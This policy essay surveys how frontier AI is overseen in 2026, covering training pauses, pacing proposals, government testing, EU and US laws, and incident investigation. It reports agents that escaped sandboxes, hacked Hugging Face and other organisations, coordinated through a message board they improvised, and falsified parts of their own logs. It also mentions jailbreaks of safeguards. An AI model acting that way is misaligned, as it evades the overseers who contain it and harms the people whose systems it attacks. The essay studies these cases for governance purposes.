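These safeguards soon proved inadequate. OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a sandbox again in September, and the company paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Agents had also accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also delayed releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

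Training resumed on 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No committee could act that quickly, but OpenAI decides when to stop a model and when to let it resume. OpenAI also wrote the test for resuming in August, judged that it had passed, and had another escape about a month later. An outside body with the power to refuse a restart might have asked for stronger evidence. It might also have accepted the August repairs, since the company's own experts evidently thought they were good enough.

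In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, the companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

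Their joint reply, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, mentions neither the request nor a pause. The companies said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) writes that the reply strongly suggests no collapse of encryption is imminent. Both companies nevertheless urged a faster move to newer encryption methods and are speeding up their own.

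The companies' argument is reasonable for flaws that already exist, because the mathematics is weak whether or not anyone looks. It is less convincing for the models themselves, which a thief could copy and use to find more flaws. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in overseeing this research, because it has good reason to want dangerous findings kept secret but could use a secret weakness in encryption for spying. The government appears to have learned of these weaknesses because the companies told it, and relying on companies to report their findings is an unreliable way to decide what research to stop.

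Cryptographers have started to organise as the biologists did. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), experts formed an emergency Cryptography Incident Review Group after Anthropic disclosed that its models had found a new but impractical attack on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have formal power over research. In September 2026, he called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*), and in November he outlined possible legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

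Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes the main provisions, under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted.

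A separate rule would slow the use of AI models to build better ones. After completing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Evaluators could use this time to look for problems before the new model influenced its successors.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, supports both powers but thinks they are too weak. Using its own model, his group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company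 that could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps would lose less time. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and seek an international agreement to slow down. He also doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements about which training to block, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. This is a serious difficulty because a company that loses a dispute will call the decision arbitrary whatever procedure the agency followed.

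Anthropic has begun applying a milder version to itself. It delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help build others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and linked the difference to pressure from investors. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

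David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies were asking for rules with fixed costs that smaller competitors could not afford, and that the rules would not suit the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. Carney (2026) had made a similar complaint in September in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business does not need to capture rules it created.

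The suspicion is fair, but the objection applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Assessments and outside testing cost money, which would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic. But a law limited to frontier models would mostly not cover the small custom models that Sacks worries about, and a waiting period could help smaller rivals catch up while the leader waits. If Congress defined "significantly greater capabilities" by comparing each model only with the same company's previous one, however, the rule would also slow those rivals. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, and extending the law to those would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

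*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, September 2026) reports that Sacks has also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. The pauses prove him right. But Anthropic's choice of 14 days instead of 60 suggests that a company acting alone will slow down only a little. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

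According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Cambridge's example offers some support for this, because the city made the voluntary NIH guidelines binding when Congress had not.

### Conditions on money and computing power

Until such a law exists, the bodies that provide AI researchers with resources could set their own conditions. Public funders can already do this for universities. A funder could copy NIH and require any laboratory that takes its money to follow containment rules in all its AI research, including projects it doesn't fund. It could also require a risk assessment before training starts, and pay in stages so that it can stop a project midway.

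Frontier developers have little reason to accept such terms from a research funder. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock offering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Large investors and lenders could demand safety conditions before providing that much money, but they have much less leverage afterward, and many of them want products sooner.

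Computing providers are better placed to intervene. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent at least some of them from cloud companies. A provider could refuse to start a very large job until the customer showed that an outside body had reviewed it, and could reserve the right to cut off the power if a model escaped. It can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it could also help enforce the limits on computing power that Lifland favours.

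A cloud provider would know little about what a customer was doing with its computers. Customers have good reasons to keep their data and methods private, and a dangerous experiment and a harmless one could produce similar patterns of use. Some providers have also invested in the developers they serve, or compete with them, so they might be too lenient with a partner or too strict with a rival. If a provider set conditions on research, a developer could move to another provider or build its own data centre, so a provider acting alone would mostly lose business. The conditions would work best if the government required every large provider to impose them and let someone else judge the research.

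## What can government agencies do before an AI system is released?

A government can set rules for every cloud provider and developer in its territory. It also has four powers that private overseers lack unless the state grants them. It can compel a company to hand over information, forbid a release, fine a company that disobeys, and test a model using classified knowledge. Classified knowledge matters because judging whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon requires facts that governments keep secret.

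Agencies rarely use all four powers together. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until its maker supplies good enough evidence. American and British testing institutes examine the most capable AI models but cannot stop their release. The European Union, California and New York impose legal duties on developers but let them release models without permission. In June 2026 the US government improvised a way to withdraw a model by using an export law.

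### Approval before sale

The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The lowest-risk devices mostly need no review. Others reach the market by three main routes:

| Route | Which devices use it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already lawfully on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective |
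| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safeguards such as testing and labelling give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives the same assurance for this particular device |

In 2018 the FDA allowed sales of IDx-DR through its De Novo route. The software looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and almost 90 percent of those without it. A review board would have judged the plan for that trial, but the FDA judged the results and could have blocked sales if they were poor.

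Well over nine in ten AI devices go through a lighter test, the 510(k) route, where a company can often rely on running its software on stored scans and comparing the output with experts' readings. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals have already collected. For 93, the summaries did not report testing at more than one site. Software that works well in one hospital can do worse in another with different scanners and patients. FDA reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, so the evidence may have been better than the summaries suggest.

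Some problems surface soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 devices it examined. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean a simple software fix, but the timing suggests that reviewers or companies could have caught some of these faults earlier.

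By July 2025 the FDA's public list had about 1,250 AI devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. The agency says the list is not comprehensive. It relies largely on how companies describe their products in public documents, so it can miss a device if the company doesn't mention AI in the summary. The list also records only authorisations, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use a device or whether patients are better off.

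A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, and software changes more often than a physical device such as a hip implant. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, their risks, how it will test each one, and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can, for example, retrain its software on images from a new scanner and release the update without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. It cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

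A frontier developer could use a similar plan for routine updates. But the maker of a scan reader knows what it wants to improve, whereas a frontier developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. The FDA's method also depends on intended use. Reviewers can ask whether software detects eye disease accurately enough to help patients, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The FDA usually doesn't review a chatbot that answers medical questions if its maker does not market it for diagnosis or treatment.

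The burden of proof is the more useful thing to copy. A device company cannot sell its product until it has produced the evidence. Under most AI law, a company can release its model first, and an official who is worried about it then has to find the evidence.

### Testing without a veto

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main American body for testing frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and works through agreements with developers. MeriTalk reports that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

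By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who stole it or got around its refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

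Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of a government department and employs many technical specialists, but it is not a regulator, and developers give it early access to their systems voluntarily.

A finding by either body can change a product if the developer agrees. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. These problems were easy for an engineer to fix, and OpenAI had good reason to fix them. It would be harder to get a developer to act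 on a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, because the institutes could only warn the company, its government or the public.

The lack of a veto has advantages. Companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them, and testers can report doubts without having to defend a ban in court. But access lasts only as long as both the company and the government want it, and a new administration can change what testers look for. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether models act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

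Government testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. A government tester therefore needs containment as good as it would demand from a company.

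### Legal duties in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act largely exempts research, so these duties matter most around release.

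The details are in a Code of Practice that companies may sign. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The Code suggests searching through, for example, a public call lasting 20 business days. The exception for failed searches is understandable while good evaluators are scarce, but it also gives companies less reason to help increase the supply.

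The Code contains the most detailed safety rules for frontier models, but it binds only the companies that signed it. Schwab and colleagues explain that a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the European Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone.

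Since August 2026, the Commission has also had stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are close to a veto, but the Commission must find the problem first, and by then the model may already be on sale.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Independent bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI built into products that already need an outside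 check, such as many medical devices.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained, fairly, that they could not comply with requirements whose technical standards did not exist. But the delay leaves people who apply for jobs and loans without the promised protection for another 16 months.

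### Legal duties in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

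One provision lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a careful lawyer might advise the company to promise very little.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which could build expertise that an ordinary prosecutor lacks.

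| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Can the regulator stop a release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | No approval needed; the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | No | $1 million per violation |
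| RAISE Act | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million fine would matter little to a company that can raise billions from investors. The state laws probably work more through publicity, because when a company publishes a false statement about its safety, prosecutors, journalists and its own staff have something specific to challenge.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

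Even these modest duties are unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI, as of the end of July 2026, in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

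Companies and public bodies mostly don't share their assessments. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions required anyone to share the result with a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea legally required developers in all sectors of the economy to assess risks. Like the British institute, almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on what it found.

The study counts what legal texts require, so it cannot show whether companies obey them or treat official guidance as compulsory. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU look thorough. Still, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because however the rules are classified, a voluntary evaluation by a body without powers leaves the final decision with the developer.

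### How American testing stopped being voluntary

The US had no federal licensing law for AI models in 2026, yet by the end of June the government was deciding when some of them could reach the public. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street executives. In May, President Trump cancelled a ceremony to sign an order on such models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

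*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the NSA deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order covered only cyber risks, so a model dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Under one clause, the order could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

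Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because the order invoked no statute that would allow it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department tried another statute.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the US and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no specific details of the danger.

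The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

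Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for outsiders to check. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Government testers had also helped to probe Fable before its release. But the Commerce Department's expert testers had no veto, and a different part of the department used one after a company's report. An agency with both expert testers and a veto could have asked the testers whether the finding was serious before cutting off every customer.

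The order's legal basis was also doubtful. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a chatbot counts, since the user sees answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. That would weaken any government argument that chatbot access counts because rivals can train their own models on the answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries. A customer sued on 23 June.

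The government treated OpenAI more leniently over GPT-5.6. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that this should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described tighter control, reporting that the government had to approve each customer and that there were around 20 at launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

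Officials finished the promised framework in early August but did not publish it, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

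In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He points out that OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

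The arrangement puts pressure on companies as licensing would, but it is less orderly. A company seeking FDA approval knows roughly what evidence to submit, receives a formal decision and can appeal. In June, AI developers had no published standard to meet, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

### Can officials use this power well?

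The government may lack the people to judge frontier models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed June's improvised decisions on a failure to hire experts and described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported. His criticism applies more to the officials who can block a model than to CAISI, which has tested dozens. Hiring would help, and so would giving the experts a formal role in the decision.

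The length of the review is a harder problem. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, and it usually judges one narrow function. The June order allows at most 30 days to review a general-purpose model, which the Congressional Research Service warns may be too short to identify the risks. But a longer review would delay useful tools for defenders as well as attackers, and it would be expensive for developers, whose rivals release new models every few months. Testing during training would ease this conflict, because evaluators would already know the model when the company wanted to release it.

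Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to look harmless on it, and attackers could learn which techniques worried the agency most. These reasons don't justify hiding who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out when officials previewed the framework, so smaller competitors may have to follow rules they have never seen.

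Close cooperation also risks capture. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside its evaluators. This would improve the tests, but it could also leave officials dependent on a company they might need to refuse, much as the FDA depends on fees from the device makers it reviews. Congress could reduce this risk by charging every frontier developer a fee and letting the testers buy their own computers.

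The most serious objection is that a government could use its control over releases to punish critics or extract favours. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including on what a model may say. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien on the day of the order that the NSA director's discretion might let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies like Anthropic. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, but under a different law.

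Anthropic was already fighting the same government over a contract. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence work. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

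Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that, given this history, it was hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or from a wish to hurt a company the government disliked. Some evidence supports the safety explanation. Officials restored Fable within three weeks, and they also restricted OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Conner, a severe critic, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the letter gave no explanation, so the public had to guess at the government's motives, and a safety regulator should not let that happen.

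The Pentagon case also shows that a customer's interests can conflict with an overseer's. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military customer may reasonably fear that a supplier will change or switch off a system during a war. A safety regulator would usually want the developer to keep that ability, so it can correct or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. If the same officials represent both interests, they can treat a safety feature as a sign of disloyalty.

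Anthropic's June statement supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases, and Amodei later included it in his plan. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could also give the decision to an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military, and require it to publish its reasons, except for classified details. A determined president could still pressure the agency, but a company would have written reasons to challenge in court.

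## Who investigates and punishes after an AI system causes harm?

Even a careful licensing agency will approve some systems that later cause harm. Someone then has to find the cause, punish anyone who broke the rules and compensate the people who were hurt. One body would struggle to do all of this well, because engineers who expect their words to lead to a fine or a lawsuit have reason to say little. American aviation therefore divides the work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds out why an aircraft crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can penalise the airline, and courts award damages.

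Courts and some agencies can punish harm caused by AI systems, but AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. When models under test broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies that built the models led the investigations.

### How crash investigators work

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It is not part of the Department of Transportation or the FAA, according to NTSB guidance (2024). The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

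This independence lets the NTSB criticise the regulator. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the design of the local airspace posed an intolerable risk, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The FAA manages that airspace, so an FAA inquiry would have had to judge its own agency's work.

The U.S. Code allows the NTSB to subpoena witnesses and evidence. Most of its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies. Those agencies can help gather facts but cannot help decide the probable cause. If the attorney general concludes that the accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead.

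The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that an aircraft maker, for example, can supply engineers but not lawyers. The engineers report to the NTSB and check its account of the facts, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the report. Their company can propose its own findings. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, but the people who built an aircraft often know best how it could fail.

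An investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months and ends with a public report and, often, safety recommendations. Another section of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages, but the evidence itself can still reach a court. Although victims' lawyers cannot join the investigation team, they can later obtain the factual records, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal explains. The board can therefore name a cause without deciding who pays, and the victims can still sue.

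The NTSB cannot issue fines or enforce its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on its urgent recommendations after the Washington collision, but in summer 2026 the NTSB was still urging Congress to pass a final bill on the rest. Its access to information is also limited in practice, as its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told FedScoop that the FAA had denied investigators some reports and that many people had been afraid to talk to them. The board is also vulnerable to politics. Local 10 (2025) reported that the Trump administration abruptly removed its vice chair in May 2025.

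### Who investigated the 2026 testing incidents

The three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were testing how well their models could hack, which usually means asking a model to break into a mock target inside a sandbox.

| Developer | What its models did | How the incident came to light | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped isolation and attacked Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its models four days later | OpenAI, with outside advisers; two research groups separately studied the models' behaviour |
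| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems through an internet connection that should have been closed | Anthropic searched its old tests after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic and its testing contractor, with an outside review planned |
| Meta | Broke into an unnamed organisation's systems | Meta disclosed it on 5 August | Meta said it was investigating |

OpenAI gave outsiders the most access. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the company's account of the incident. OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to publish their own findings. Three researchers from the two groups spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that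 were supposed to be isolated from one another had improvised a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Unlike NTSB investigators, they depended on the company's invitation. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

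The terms also kept METR away from some of the most important questions, because its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI says an internal team noticed activity on a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. The company made repairs and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. A crash investigator would ask why the warning never reached the right people.

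In a letter to OpenAI, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) dismissed the exercise as the work of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data after it pointed out gaps. But Casar's unanswered questions are reasonable. He asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access, whether staff had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident.

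Anthropic's case shows how easily an incident can stay hidden. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins dating back to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees a company will disclose the next incident.

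Meta revealed much less, in a statement that Huo (2026) called brief and vague in a radio interview. Irregular, a contractor, had set up the faulty test environments for both Anthropic and Meta. It told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Each developer could investigate only its own tests, but a national investigator could have checked every company that used Irregular.

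On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to President Trump from 15 people, most of them at advocacy and research groups. ARI (2026) and the other signatories asked his administration to investigate the OpenAI incident with the help of independent auditors. They wanted the investigation to establish how the breach occurred, whether the safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent another. The findings would support rules on disclosure, testing before deployment and the release of dangerous models. The request covered only this incident and would not have made anyone responsible for investigating later ones.

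### What an AI investigator would need

*'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported in September that some experts had called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The agency would need the power to make companies preserve and hand over their records, including those of unreleased models. It would also need authority over contractors and permission to investigate near misses, which can reveal dangers before anyone dies.

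The technical work would differ from a crash investigation. METR's researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes. The agents under investigation had also found a way to fake parts of their own records, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore need records that the model cannot alter, as well as its own computing power. It could also run the same model again under controlled conditions, which nobody can do with a crashed plane.

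Two years would be too long to wait for answers, because a developer may release several new models in that time. The investigator could publish urgent recommendations before finishing the investigation, as the NTSB does.

An investigative body would also need to sit outside the agencies that test, promote or buy AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An investigator in that position might hesitate to blame a government decision.

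### Who can punish a company

Government agencies do most of the punishing, under laws that predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. The company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

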